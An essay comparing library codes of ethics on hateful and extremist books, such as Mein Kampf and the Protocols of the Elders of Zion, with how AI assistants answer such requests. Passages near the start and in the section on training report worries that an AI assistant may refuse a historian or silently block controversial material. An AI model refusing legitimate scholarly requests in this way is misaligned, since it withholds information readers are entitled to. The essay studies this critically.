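# What librarians' ethics can teach AI assistants about extremist and hateful material

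## Why compare an AI assistant with a librarian?

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers people in conversation. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. People ask assistants about nearly everything, including racist pamphlets, the manifestos of murderers and the founding books of movements that later killed millions. Librarians have had the same requests for much longer. They have argued for nearly a century about how to give readers access to ideas that most people, librarians included, find hateful, and they have written down much of their practice in codes of ethics, buying policies and complaint procedures.

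Companies have been building AI assistants for only a few years, but they already share some vocabulary with librarians. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the rules the company writes for its models, cites regard for "intellectual freedom" as one reason the models should not choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own idea of what is good for society. Library codes use that phrase for the right to seek and receive information from all points of view without restriction. The library field is also taking an interest in AI. In *Ethics Case Studies of Artificial Intelligence for Library and Information Professionals*, Cox (2025) argues that librarians' calling to promote access to knowledge gives them a distinctive view of AI. One of his worries is that software may block anything controversial as a precaution, without readers noticing.

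### Who asks for such material

Hateful material demeans or dehumanises people for a characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Extremist material promotes an ideology that justifies violence or the removal of other people's basic rights. The two overlap heavily, but a book of jokes about disabled people can be hateful without having a political programme, and a tract calling for armed revolt and a party dictatorship can be extremist without demeaning anyone's race or faith. Farrugia (2024), in *Controversial Materials in Academic Libraries*, warns that what counts as extreme varies with the person, the place and the period, and that people use the word to discredit their opponents. A definition only partly solves this problem, because somebody still has to judge whether a text justifies violence.

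People want to see extremist or hateful material for many reasons. A student is writing an essay on Nazi ideology, or a historian is comparing editions. A content moderator, who decides whether posts break a platform's rules, needs to know what a coded phrase refers to. Someone who found a leaflet on the doormat wants to know what it accuses them of, and a mother wants to understand an unfamiliar slogan her son repeated. Many people are just curious. Others half believe the material already, and a few want to use it to recruit.

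A student and an extremist can ask a librarian or an AI assistant for the same material in the same words. When a critical edition of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* came out in Germany in 2016, the university library in Magdeburg decided to lend it. In *Hitler, Mein Kampf als bibliothekarische Aufgabe*, Regener (2016) asked how staff would know whether a first-time visitor requesting the book was a first-semester history student or a far-right supporter who did not look the part. AI assistants have much the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its models rarely have full information about a user's situation or intent, or about what the user will do with the answer. Guessing is also risky, because the guess may rest on who the person seems to be. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of language models for library reference work, notes that human librarians, despite their best intentions,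 have served people differently depending on their demographic group.

One response is to admit only readers with a good reason. Charlie Dortch, a retired museum curator in Western Australia, found *Mein Kampf* in his public library and then heard from his granddaughter that a local school library had it too. He told Perth Voice Interactive, in *Charlie's struggle* (2020), that only libraries used by researchers of political history should shelve it. Regener had considered a similar rule, requiring students to bring a lecturer's note confirming a scholarly purpose. He rejected it because it would shut out interested members of the public in the town and region, whom his library also served, and because anyone with an internet connection could read the text anyway, without annotations and perhaps on a far-right website.

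### Access and endorsement

Giving access to a work or an idea means making it possible for someone to find, read or understand it. Endorsing it means saying or implying that it is true, good or worth following.

A library can hold *Mein Kampf* without endorsing it. *Stocking 'Mein Kampf' not a struggle for area libraries* (Lozano, 2011) reported that the public library in Arlington, Virginia, had lost two copies, worn out a third and bought a new one. Neighbouring Fairfax had 25 copies. Arlington's spokesman, Peter Golkin, said that the library's mission was to provide access to information, some of it "historically unpleasant"; readers borrowed the book regularly and nobody had complained. Some libraries put this distinction in writing. Menlo Park Library's *Library Collection Development Policy* (2024) states that the library neither approves nor disapproves of the views in its collection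 and that including an item does not mean endorsing it.

Now suppose the library moves its copy to a table by the door, under a sign that reads "Recommended reading". Access has barely changed, since anyone who wanted the book could already borrow it. But most visitors will take the sign to mean that the library thinks well of the book, whatever the staff intended.

Bookshops have come close to testing this. In 2011 a Virgin Megastore in Doha put an Arabic translation of *Mein Kampf* in its recommended section for a day. The company said afterwards that the tag was not an endorsement of the author or the content, but it took the book off display after a customer complained, according to HuffPost UK's *Doha Virgin Megastore Put Hitler's Mein Kampf On 'Recommended Reading List'*. A branch of the British chain Waterstone's put the book in a seasonal window display as "an essential read". The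 full staff card, reproduced in The Christian Post's *Bookstore Accused of Promoting Hitler's 'Mein Kampf' Apologizes*, recommended it to anyone trying to understand one of history's most despicable figures and called it a warning to future generations. A person can therefore recommend reading a book while condemning its contents, but a passer-by who sees only the window and the festive sticker won't know about the condemnation. Waterstone's apologised for the stickers and told its branches to keep the book out of their politics sections, but continued to sell it, according to The JC's *Waterstones backs down over Mein Kampf*.

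Access also comes in degrees. In September 2021 a group of residents asked the public library in Haliburton County, Ontario, to replace its plain copy of *Mein Kampf* with an annotated edition. The library's head agreed with the idea but could find the edition they wanted only in German and French. Meanwhile, he kept the old copy in his office for anyone who needed it, according to Tiffin in *Freedom to read*. Readers could still get the book, but a shy one might not ask. Regener counts both locking a book away and deliberately making it harder to reach as censorship. Brown (2026) similarly argues in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that if a social media platform hides a post from people's feeds, so that only those who search for it will see it, the platform needs to justify that just as it would need to justify deleting the post.

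An assistant can't separate access from presentation as easily as a librarian, who can hand over a book without comment. The assistant usually answers in its own words, so its tone and framing reach the reader along with the information.

### What librarians do, and what shapes an assistant's answer

Three parts of library work matter for the comparison. The first is selection, which means choosing which works to acquire and keep. Magdeburg bought three copies of the critical edition, one for the reading room and two for loan. The second is description. Librarians write the catalogue record, assign subject headings and decide where a book is shelved. This can involve a judgement about truth. Farrugia points out that a cataloguer has to put Holocaust denial either under history or under antisemitism. Some libraries also attach a warning, a practice called labelling. The third is answering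 questions, often through a reference interview, a conversation in which the librarian finds out what a person needs to know.

An assistant has no such division of labour. Three layers shape what it writes: training, written rules and content filters.

An AI model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up facts, styles and prejudices from it. Choosing what goes into that collection resembles a librarian's selection of books, except that the developer cannot easily remove a single book's influence from the finished model. The developer then trains the model further, rewarding the kinds of answer it wants and discouraging others. Whether an assistant explains a racist text or refuses depends in large part on this later stage.

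The written rules describe the kinds of answer the developer wants. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, trains its models against a "constitution" of principles, while OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec"; *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, describes both. OpenAI's document separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which a user can change by asking. The company revises it from time to time, most recently in October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. Developers apply these rules largely through training, which is imprecise. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the rules, teach behaviour that conflicts with them, and miss situations that come up only in real use. An assistant may therefore refuse a historian or help a propagandist even though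 nobody at the company intended it.

A content filter is a separate program that blocks a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. If it reacts mainly to certain phrases, it can block a scholar's quotation as well as a recruiter's slogan. A user who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the filter or the model. Library readers are usually better off. The residents in Haliburton County, for example, had a form to fill in and a named person who had to deal with it.

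### A library or a librarian?

It is also unclear whether an AI assistant is more like a library's collection or a librarian. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines this question philosophically. It starts from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a "cultural technology" like a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or aims. The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because a chain of copying leads back to a writer who meant him. Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that much of this new text can still draw its meaning from human originals, because the model carries over their structure as well as their words.

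Lederman and Mahowald find one case much harder to reconcile with the view that models are like libraries. Models sometimes seem to invent a name for something they have just made up, so the name can't be traced back to an earlier text. The simplest explanation would be that the model has something like beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that it does, at least for those who give some credence to the theory that a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well.

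This dispute probably settles less about hateful material than one might hope. A thousand leaflets from a photocopier can frighten a neighbourhood even though the photocopier has no opinions. Readers also have an interest in getting information, whatever the machine turns out to be. Brown separates whether chatbots have speech rights from users' right to receive information, which he thinks may make some kinds of chatbot regulation illegitimate.

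### One reader, six requests

The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a useful test because it is known to be false. It purports to be the minutes of secret meetings at which Jewish leaders planned to take control of the world's politics, money and press. The meetings never happened and the leaders never existed. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *An Antisemitic Conspiracy* traces the text to a St Petersburg newspaper, which first printed it in 1903. In 1921 *The Times* of London showed that much of it came from Maurice Joly's *Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu*, a French political satire of 1864 that does not mention Jews.

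*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* kept circulating after it was exposed as a forgery. Joseph Goebbels, later Hitler's propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that he thought the book was a forgery but believed in its "inner" truth. The Nazi Party's publishing house had issued 22 editions by 1938. Translators have put the text into dozens of languages, and publishers have kept altering it to fit current events. Some recent versions blame Jews for the attacks of September 11, 2001, or for COVID-19.

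In 2003 the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt caused an outcry by the way it displayed an Arabic translation of the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*. An Egyptian weekly reported that the book lay among the holy books of the monotheistic religions, next to a Torah (summarised in MEMRI's *Jewish Holy Books On Display at the Alexandria Library*, 2003). The library's director denied this in *Serageldin Issues a Public Statement about "Protocols of the Elders of Zion"* (Serageldin, 2003). He said that the book had been in a showcase for curiosities and was a well-known fabrication, but he withdrew it and admitted that showing it had been bad judgement. The two accounts differ mainly on what lay beside the book.

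Suppose, then, that a reader has come across the title somewhere and turns to an assistant. The reader makes six requests:

1. What is it?
2. Where can I read it?
3. Explain this passage.
4. Translate this page I have pasted.
5. State its case as its believers would.
6. Write a new version for today.

Any of the people described earlier might make any of these requests. A teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda might ask for the believers' case, a moderator might ask for an updated version to learn what to look out for, and a recruiter might begin by asking where to find a copy. Reference librarians routinely help readers find a copy or understand the believers' case, but hardly any of them has had to decide whether to write a new edition of the *Protocols* for a reader. Which library norms apply to which of these requests?

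## What do librarians' codes say about offensive material, and on what grounds?

Many arguments about hateful books in libraries start from the *Library Bill of Rights* (1939), a one-page document from the American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for librarians in the United States. ALA's council has amended it six times. None of its seven current articles mentions hatred, but two apply to hateful material. Under Article I, libraries should not exclude material because of the origin, background or views of the people who made it, so Hitler's authorship is no reason to refuse *Mein Kampf*. Under Article II, libraries should offer "all points of view on current and historical issues" and should not remove anything because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval".

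The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* fits this wording awkwardly, because it presents a point of view but is a forgery. Until 1967 a librarian could have avoided this difficulty, because Article II protected only works "of sound factual authority". ALA then dropped those words, so a book no longer loses its protection for being false.

Accuracy returns in the interpretations, the longer policies in which ALA explains how to apply the document. ALA's current policy manual (2026) lists accuracy among the legitimate reasons for adding or removing a work, together with cost, relevance, use and local interest. ALA says libraries should judge works containing once-common views that now seem offensive or harmful by the same criteria as everything else, and should consider giving readers some context before considering removal. Controversy should never be the only reason for removing a book, and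 ALA also counts refusing to buy one merely because it might cause trouble as censorship. Libraries also may not cut out the offensive pages and keep the rest.

A librarian may therefore turn down a new edition of the *Protocols* because it is false and nobody in the town has asked for it, but not because it is hateful. It will often be hard to tell which reason the librarian acted on, since someone who detests the book can always cite its inaccuracy. The profession's representatives broadly support the policies. American Libraries' *Council II* (2025) reports that the association's council approved eleven revised interpretations in a single vote, by 130 to 1.

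Librarians and publishers drew up ALA's *The Freedom to Read Statement* in 1953 in response to Senator Joseph McCarthy's attempts to remove reading matter, according to American Libraries' *The State of America's Libraries*. The statement's first proposition, in ALA's current revised wording, recommends making available even views "considered dangerous by the majority". The second states that people who publish, lend or sell books "do not need to endorse every idea or presentation they make available", and librarians cite it when somebody complains about a hateful book.

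This second proposition frees librarians from having to answer for the contents of their shelves, but it also restricts them. ALA argues that librarians would harm the public interest if they made their own political, moral or aesthetic views the standard for what should circulate. A librarian who wants the protection has to accept the restriction too. Whether readers take a book's presence as approval is a separate dispute.

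The ALA Code of Ethics also dates from 1939, and it deals more with librarians' conduct than with their collections. Librarians are to give accurate, unbiased and courteous responses to all requests, resist efforts to censor library resources, keep their personal beliefs from interfering with access, and protect the confidentiality of what people read and ask. If a reader asks what the *Protocols* is, the librarian should therefore say that it is a forgery, because any other answer would be inaccurate. The librarian should also help the reader find a copy, whatever the librarian's own opinion of it. The code's preamble describes its principles as a framework that cannot settle particular cases.

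### Codes outside the United States

The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), which represents the profession worldwide, approved a code of ethics through its governing board in August 2012. IFLA (2012) starts from the human need to share information and the rights that follow from it, whereas ALA's older texts appeal to the American constitution and American democracy. IFLA (2012) rejects censorship by governments, religious bodies and civil groups, and commits librarians to neutrality in collecting and service. It also states, near the beginning, that librarians have "social responsibility", which ALA added to its own code of ethics only much later. IFLA describes the clauses as suggestions and does not expect full compliance.

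The British and Canadian statements treat the law as the limit on what libraries may provide. The Canadian Federation of Library Associations holds that everyone in Canada has a right to the full range of ideas and opinion, subject only to the constitution and the law, and that only the courts may narrow that right. It expects libraries to defend lawful expression that some people find unacceptable. Britain's Chartered Institute of Library and Information Professionals took much the same position in 2005, stating that libraries should not exclude published material on moral, political, religious or racial grounds if it has not incurred a legal penalty.

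On paper this is close to the American position, since ALA also refers repeatedly to constitutionally protected speech. But the laws differ a good deal, so librarians following almost identical clauses could end up with different collections. American courts protect nearly all hateful speech, and even calls for violence, unless the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. Canada and Britain both have criminal offences of promoting or stirring up racial hatred.

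Some British librarians have been uneasy about the American approach. Hendry (1999), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, reviewed a book whose foreword, by Bob Usherwood, described the First Amendment as letting loose "a torrent of hatred", and asked whether such literature was acceptable. The book, also called *The limits of tolerance* (Curry, 1997), surveyed practising librarians in Britain and Canada. According to its catalogue description, professional standards give some guidance, but individual librarians' attitudes determine what those standards mean in practice.

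### Hearing false opinions

The codes mostly state their principles without arguing for them. Macdonald (2023) notes that intellectual freedom is a theme throughout ALA's main documents, but that the association never presents it as a worked-out concept. In a 2000 article, *The Ethical Presuppositions behind the Library Bill of Rights*, the philosophers Martin Frické, Kay Mathiesen and Don Fallis examined utilitarian, natural-rights and social-contract theories as possible foundations for the document and criticised its absolute tone.

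Woodward's *Introduction* divides the possible defences of access to hateful books into two kinds. Some appeal to consequences, holding that access does more good than harm. Others appeal to duty, holding that it would be wrong to keep the books from people even if doing so had good results. Woodward considered this distinction only the beginning of an inquiry, but it is useful because the two kinds of defence have different weaknesses.

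John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument from consequences. Mill gave three reasons for hearing an opinion that nearly everyone rejects. It might be true, and those who silence it assume they can't be mistaken. It might be partly true, and supply something the accepted view lacks. And even if it is wholly false, people who never hear the truth challenged will hold it as a "dead dogma", without knowing the grounds for it. The Freedom to Read Statement, which librarians and publishers wrote in 1953, borrows the third reason almost directly. It says, under its first proposition, that people need to know not only what they believe but why.

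Mill's first two reasons barely apply to the *Protocols*, because there is no serious chance that the secret meetings took place and no useful fragment of truth in the claim that they did. His third reason is stronger. A student who has compared the text with Joly's satire can see how the forger worked, and can explain it to a cousin who has just met the story online. But this works only if the exposure is as easy to find as the lie and the reader cares about evidence. The second condition can fail, as it did with Goebbels, who thought the book a forgery and believed in it anyway. Mill's third reason also doesn't justify a library buying twenty-five plain copies, since a single annotated one would give readers most of the benefit.

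Mill excluded incitement from his argument. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish a speaker for saying the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A library book is nearly always more like the newspaper, but a leaflet calling for an attack on a particular family this evening is more like the speech, so Mill gives a librarian no reason to hand it out.

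Tony Doyle's *A Utilitarian Case for Intellectual Freedom in Libraries* (2001) argues more openly from consequences. A utilitarian judges a policy by its total effect on people's welfare, so the defence works only if librarians are poor at predicting which books will harm which readers, withholding a book prevents little harm, and a habit of withholding does real damage. These conditions seem plausible for *Mein Kampf*, which hundreds of people may borrow from a large library without incident and which anyone can find online. It is less plausible that they hold for every conceivable text. If a manifesto regularly moved a few of its readers to murder, a utilitarian would want to withhold it, unless staff who were allowed to make exceptions would make so many bad ones that a rule of access without exceptions still led to better results.

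Much therefore depends on how well anyone can identify the exceptions. This argument doesn't treat known falsehoods as a special case, since a false book may be harmless if nobody believes it and accurate information may also get people killed.

### Citizens and censors

The codes also appeal to democracy. ALA argues in the Freedom to Read Statement that a democracy adapts better to change when its citizens can choose among conflicting opinions, and that dictatorships survive by suppressing challenges to orthodoxy. The argument is strongest for extremist political works, because voters have good reason to read the programme of a party that wants to abolish elections before they vote. It is much weaker for a book of jokes about disabled people, because the book contains no political proposal for voters to judge.

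It also relies on citizens being able to sort good information from bad. The statement openly expresses trust in Americans to recognise propaganda and misinformation, and to decide for themselves what to believe. That trust is a form of respect, but it is also a claim about human psychology, which may be true of some readers and some kinds of propaganda but not others. A convincing lie about who controls the government leaves a voter worse equipped to choose. Incitement does more direct damage, because people who are afraid of violence may stop voting or speaking in public. A defender of democratic self-government can therefore support wide access to false and hateful books, on the ground that citizens need to see and answer them, and still want the law to stop incitement.

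The argument from distrust of censors is more pessimistic and probably stronger, because it holds even if hateful books have no value. It depends only on the claim that people with the power to remove them would, over time, remove the wrong things. ALA wants readers to have a broader range of ideas than any single librarian, publisher, government or church holds.

Recent figures suggest who would use a power to remove "harmful" books, and which books they would target. According to Tepe (2026), in *ALA Councilor Report*, a briefing for the board of the Ohio Library Council, ALA recorded 713 attempts to censor library materials and services in 2025. Pressure groups, officials and other decision makers started 92 per cent of them, up from 72 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2023. Individuals started fewer than 3 per cent. The most common reasons included false claims of obscenity, LGBTQIA+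 characters, books about racism, and political or religious views that the challengers disliked. ALA collects these figures itself and campaigns against censorship, so it is not a disinterested source. The figures also cover only reported attempts and don't measure the effect of any rule.

The argument from distrust of censors is weakest where the facts are not in doubt. People can accept that the *Protocols* is a forgery without much faith in censors, so a defender has to say that the power to act on easy cases would spread to hard ones. Librarians also can't avoid exercising a similar power themselves, because shelves and budgets are finite and every purchase leaves something else out. Distrust of censors is a reason to publish the criteria for those choices and give people a way to complain, but librarians still have to choose. For incitement, the Canadian and British answer is to leave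 the judgement to courts, which at least have to hear evidence and give reasons.

### Duties to readers

Defenders of intellectual freedom who argue from duty rather than consequences usually start from the reader's autonomy. The ALA says intellectual freedom rests on respect for a person's dignity and "right to think independently". On this view, a librarian who hides a racist tract from an adult wrongs them by making a judgment they were entitled to make themselves, even if reading the tract would have done them no good.

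Respect for readers' autonomy is a good reason to provide false books, because people have reasons to read things they know to be false, and they need to look at a book to judge whether it is false. However, it doesn't justify deception by the librarian. A catalogue that presented the *Protocols* as genuine minutes would interfere with the reader's judgement about as badly as locking the book away. The duty to leave readers free to think therefore also requires librarians to tell them the truth when they ask.

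Incitement endangers people other than the reader. Autonomy explains why a library shouldn't protect readers from themselves, but it doesn't by itself explain why a neighbour should be put in danger. One reply is that a reader who commits an assault is responsible for it, and the book's author and the library are not. Most people accept this reply when the book is a history of fascism, or even *Mein Kampf*. Far fewer would accept it from someone who knowingly gave a furious man a text urging him to attack the house next door, and nothing in the codes suggests that librarians should go that far.

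Human rights extend the same idea beyond any one country. Both ALA and IFLA rely on Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to seek, receive and impart information. That right stops a government from punishing people for what they read, but it does not by itself establish that a town must spend money on a hateful book. The right also has limits. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that turned much of the Declaration into law, requires states to prohibit advocacy of racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation on that point. An appeal to international human rights therefore supports a narrower freedom for librarians than an appeal to the First Amendment.

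Some critics object to the whole tradition behind these codes. Ratcliffe (2020), in *Why intellectual freedom?*, traces the phrase from the mid-eighteenth century to 1939 and concludes that library institutions have not always given intellectual freedom the importance it has today. *Locating the Library in Institutional Oppression* goes further and leaves "enlightenment" uncapitalised, as a small protest against the mythology that surrounds the period. Historical criticism can show librarians that they chose their values and could have chosen others, but it can't show that they chose wrongly, because sound values, such as opposition to slavery, also have a history.

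### The ninth principle

In June 2021 ALA's council voted unanimously to add a ninth principle to the Code of Ethics. Under it, librarians affirm the dignity and rights of every person and work to dismantle bias, "confront inequity and oppression" and advance racial and social justice (ALA, 2021). A subgroup of the ethics committee drafted it with help from other committees, including the one responsible for intellectual freedom. Earlier that year ALA had adopted a resolution that condemned white supremacy and fascism and criticised the profession's "misplaced emphasis on neutrality". *The Libraries of Llano County* (2022), an article in ALA's journal on intellectual freedom, attributes the new principle partly to the same concern for social justice.

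The ninth principle might conflict with the older ones. If a reader asks for the *Protocols*, the librarian should give full and unbiased service under the first principle and resist censorship under the second. But the ninth commits the librarian to confronting oppression, and the book is a tool of oppression. Before 2021, a librarian could treat opposition to racism as a personal conviction and set it aside under the seventh principle, which separates personal convictions from professional duties. Since then, opposing racism has also been a professional duty, so a librarian can no longer set it aside on those grounds.

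ALA resolves the apparent conflict by holding that the new duty adds to what libraries do without removing anything from the shelves. The ninth principle lists awareness, advocacy, education, collaboration, services, and the allocation of resources and spaces as its means, but not removal. A library could host a talk about antisemitic forgeries, buy good histories of them, and still lend the *Protocols*. ALA's separate policy against prejudice supports this reading. It states that nothing in ALA's resolution on prejudice authorises "censoring, expurgation, or restrictive labeling of materials".

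This works well for a book that the library already owns, but less well for money and rooms, where giving more to one purpose usually means giving less to another. The two texts also seem to conflict over advocacy. Under the policy against prejudice, programmes that raise readers' awareness are compatible with the Library Bill of Rights as long as nobody uses them for advocacy, but the ninth principle lists advocacy as one of its methods. In the principle, the word may mean lobbying for fair treatment rather than telling readers what to think, but the text does not make this clear.

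Another defence is that intellectual freedom and social justice support each other in practice. ALA (2021) named both as core values in an August statement opposing attempts to censor material about racial injustice and Black history. The reasons listed for recent book challenges support this defence, because would-be censors often target books by and about minorities. A librarian who wants to keep those books has good reason to defend a general rule against removal. But whether the two values align depends on what censors are attacking. The defence is of little use in answering a Jewish reader who finds the *Protocols* on the open shelves and asks how keeping it there serves justice.

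Macdonald also thinks that librarians can reconcile intellectual freedom with social responsibility, but ALA's manual shows that they have not finished doing so. Its guidance on access tells librarians to give "accurate, unbiased responses to all requests". Its guidance on equity, which members were still commenting on in ALA (2025), says that library work "is not neutral". Both can be true if the first is about how to treat a reader and the second is about how institutions came to be as they are. A librarian at the desk may still wonder which to follow when a reader asks for racist propaganda.

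ALA is now merging its ethics and intellectual freedom committees, so a single group will answer such questions. Tepe says the merger is for efficiency, because ALA is shrinking. In May 2026 ALA also asked members to comment on a draft statement called "Liberty and the Library", including its philosophical grounding. The draft is meant to supplement the older texts at a time when governments are behind more of the censorship.

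## Does giving access to hateful ideas amount to approving of them?

Librarians who lend *Mein Kampf* usually answer complaints by saying that access is not endorsement. They seldom spell out why, but the reasoning probably runs like this:

1. To endorse a view is to express or imply agreement with it.
2. Librarians choose books for many reasons besides agreeing with them, such as demand, historical importance and the need to cover a subject.
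3. Readers know this, or can easily find it out.
4. So a reader who finds a hateful book on the shelf has no good reason to conclude that the library agrees with it.

The claim that giving access to ideas does not mean approving of them is convincing for a large public library. Its shelves hold *Mein Kampf* and histories of the Holocaust, and nobody could agree with both.

A librarian who buys a book does approve of it in a sense, though, by judging it worth having. A hospital librarian might buy a book of quack cancer cures so that doctors know what their patients have been reading, but would be horrified if anyone followed its advice.

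### Where the argument can fail

A library has limited shelf space and money, so it chooses each book over others. When it holds half a million volumes, a reader can learn very little about any one of them from the fact that it was chosen. But if a village library has only six books on the Second World War and one of them denies the Holocaust, the librarian chose that book over hundreds of sound histories, and a visitor would be right to wonder why.

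Placement can also imply approval. The shop in Doha that tagged *Mein Kampf* as recommended and the library in Alexandria that displayed the *Protocols* both had to explain themselves, although neither had praised the contents. According to a write-up by MCLS, a library consortium, Emily Knox, who studies book censorship, has told librarians that they endorse nothing by buying a book or putting up a display, whether for Pride or for Christianity. That seems right about buying but less clearly right about displays. Staff often put up a Pride display to make gay readers feel welcome, and it would hardly do so if those readers thought the library had no view on whether they should be welcome. *Embodiment, Endorsement, and Policy* (Knox, 2024) stresses the difference between endorsement and sponsorship. A display is arguably closer to sponsorship, since the library gives staff time and floor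 space to a subject without vouching for every book on the table.

Buying a book may also pay its author. A reader can reasonably object to her taxes going to a living writer who wants her deported. Her objection is to material support, which is different from approval, so a disclaimer about the library's opinions doesn't answer it. The library can often avoid paying the writer by buying a second-hand copy, which gives readers the same access.

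Someone who has never heard of the *Protocols* may also trust the library's authority and assume that a public institution wouldn't stock a forgery without warning people. The third premise fails for this reader because they don't know how librarians choose books and won't look up the policy. Some libraries put a note in the book itself, and an author took the city library in Münster to court over such a note.

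It is harder to deal with the targeted group's inference that the library approves. Even if the library has disclaimed approval in writing, the inference may be reasonable, because people judge an institution by its whole record. Publishers Weekly's *Once More for Those in the Back* (2022) points out that for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, libraries in many parts of the United States did not let Black people use them. ALA did not confront state library associations that barred Black librarians until the librarian E. J. Josey forced it to in 1964. A Black resident of a segregated town who heard that its library had bought a segregationist pamphlet would have had good evidence that the library agreed with it. A white newcomer who knew less about the library's record might not have drawn that conclusion.

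### Should a librarian vanish?

The second premise assumes that librarians can keep their own opinions out of their work. The best-known statement of that ideal is *The Creed of a Librarian* (1962), a pamphlet by the British librarian D. J. Foskett, which a modern defender quotes at length in HxLibraries' *The Curious Case of the Vanishing*. Foskett wrote that during reference service a librarian "ought virtually to vanish as an individual person". He wanted the librarian to become the reader's alter ego, sharing the reader's politics, religion and morals during the enquiry, and then to change like a chameleon for the next reader.

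Foskett thought librarians needed strong convictions, because a person who cares about nothing cannot enter into somebody else's enthusiasm. He also called librarians guardians of knowledge who must seek the truth, and cited a colleague's case for good books over quackery. So his librarian sets personal convictions aside when helping a reader but still draws on them when deciding which books to buy.

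Even at the desk, Foskett's creed is an odd kind of neutrality. A librarian who devotes himself "wholeheartedly" to each reader's cause in turn is taking sides, if only briefly, and would have to be as devoted to a fascist's enquiry as to a refugee's. He can find the fascist a book without that devotion, so anyone who wants to claim that access is not endorsement will find plain detachment easier to defend.

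Dudley and Wright (2022), in *The Role of Multidimensional Library Neutrality in Advancing Social Justice*, offer a more political defence. They note that the word "neutrality" appears in neither the Library Bill of Rights nor ALA's Code of Ethics, and that the profession has never adequately defined it. They borrow a scheme from political science that distinguishes three ways a state can operate. A cipher state has few interests of its own and follows the prevailing political pressure. A guardian state balances competing interests and protects the fairness of the system, while a partisan state pursues its own ends. Dudley and Wright think that libraries have officially taken the guardian's role, and that librarians who would set neutrality aside to get quick justice for particular groups want libraries to take the partisan's. The guardian is neutral roughly as a referee is, indifferent to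 who wins but strongly committed to the rules, so a library can be neutral in this sense and still have values.

Critical librarians, who study how libraries contribute to inequality, think the rules already favour one side. Robert Jensen argued in 2008 that people who claim to be neutral are not taking a position on how power is distributed, which amounts to "a passive acceptance of the existing distribution" (quoted in Evans, *LIS neutrality*). In its final report, an American Library Association working group (2022) called neutrality a myth and likewise argued that claiming it in an unequal system privileges those in power. The group proposed alternatives such as "radical empathy" and "cultural humility".

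If a library buys whatever its readers request and publishers promote, a group with few members, little money and no publisher will end up with hardly any books, even though the library has treated every request alike. That is a good reason to look for the missing books, but a much weaker reason to think that lending *Mein Kampf* endorses it. If failing to oppose the powerful counts as supporting them, a librarian who spends the morning helping people with tax forms is supporting them too, and calling an act "endorsement" no longer distinguishes it from any other.

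Much of the disagreement over neutrality comes from using the word to mean several things. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Revisiting Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (2024) asks what libraries are supposed to be neutral about. Nobody wants them to be neutral about literacy, for example. Scott and Saunders (2021), who surveyed public librarians about how they define neutrality, noted that people seem to use the term for everything from not taking sides on a controversial issue to providing information objectively and defending free speech. A librarian could accept one of these and reject another, so a count of librarians for and against neutrality would not mean much.

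Other evidence on librarians' opinions is thin. A critic in HxLibraries' *A librarian, a priest, and a prison warden walk into a bar* reads interviews by Macdonald and Birdi as showing that five of the seven participants opposed neutrality. One thought that social issues were probably more important, and another said that librarians should become advocates for causes. Seven interviews are too few to show how common such views are. Evans also cites an earlier study by Moody (2004), in which only 28 per cent of participants found that their personal beliefs conflicted with their professional role when handling controversial materials.

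Librarians can also change their minds about stocking a hateful book without changing their view of whether stocking it is an endorsement. Nancy Pearl, who ran collection development at the public library in Tulsa, Oklahoma, from 1988 to 1993, had learned at library school in the 1960s that libraries were value neutral. At an ALA conference in 2022, she said she had found Holocaust denial books offensive but thought, "sad to say", that the library needed them. After an outcry, she announced that she would not include them today. In her statement, printed by School Library Journal (2022), she argued that a reader in Tulsa would once have gone on to an encyclopedia or a librarian and probably been corrected, but would now go to Facebook and find more deniers. She did not claim that holding such a book endorses it, and her argument about consequences could be right even if nobody mistook the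 library for a supporter.

### ALA names hate groups

Many public libraries let local groups use their meeting rooms. The American Library Association (ALA) updated its guidance on this in 2018, and its council adopted the new version, *Meeting Rooms*, on 26 June. It stated that if a library lets charities and sports organisations discuss their activities in its rooms, it cannot exclude "religious, social, civic, partisan political, or hate groups". The draft had not included the words "hate groups", according to School Library Journal's *Free Speech Debate Erupts with ALA's Inclusion of Hate Groups*.

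James LaRue, who directed the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, told the journal how the words came to be included. Someone had asked whether a library must allow a Ku Klux Klan meeting. The Public Library Association disliked the first draft answer because it seemed to tie religion to hate groups, so the drafters looked for the broadest term. In the American Library Association's *ALA OIF Responds to Library Bill of Rights Meeting Room Interpretation update* (2018), LaRue said that the text created no new right and that one of its aims was to keep libraries out of court. A white supremacist group had already sued over access to library rooms, and the libraries had lost.

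Many librarians were appalled. Tyler Vachon wrote on Twitter that people who see a branch "grant space and legitimacy to hate groups" will recognise that they are no longer safe there. Others feared that the policy would drive away the librarians of colour whom the profession was trying to recruit. LaRue replied that "hate group" was an elastic term that people had applied even to Black Lives Matter and book discussion groups.

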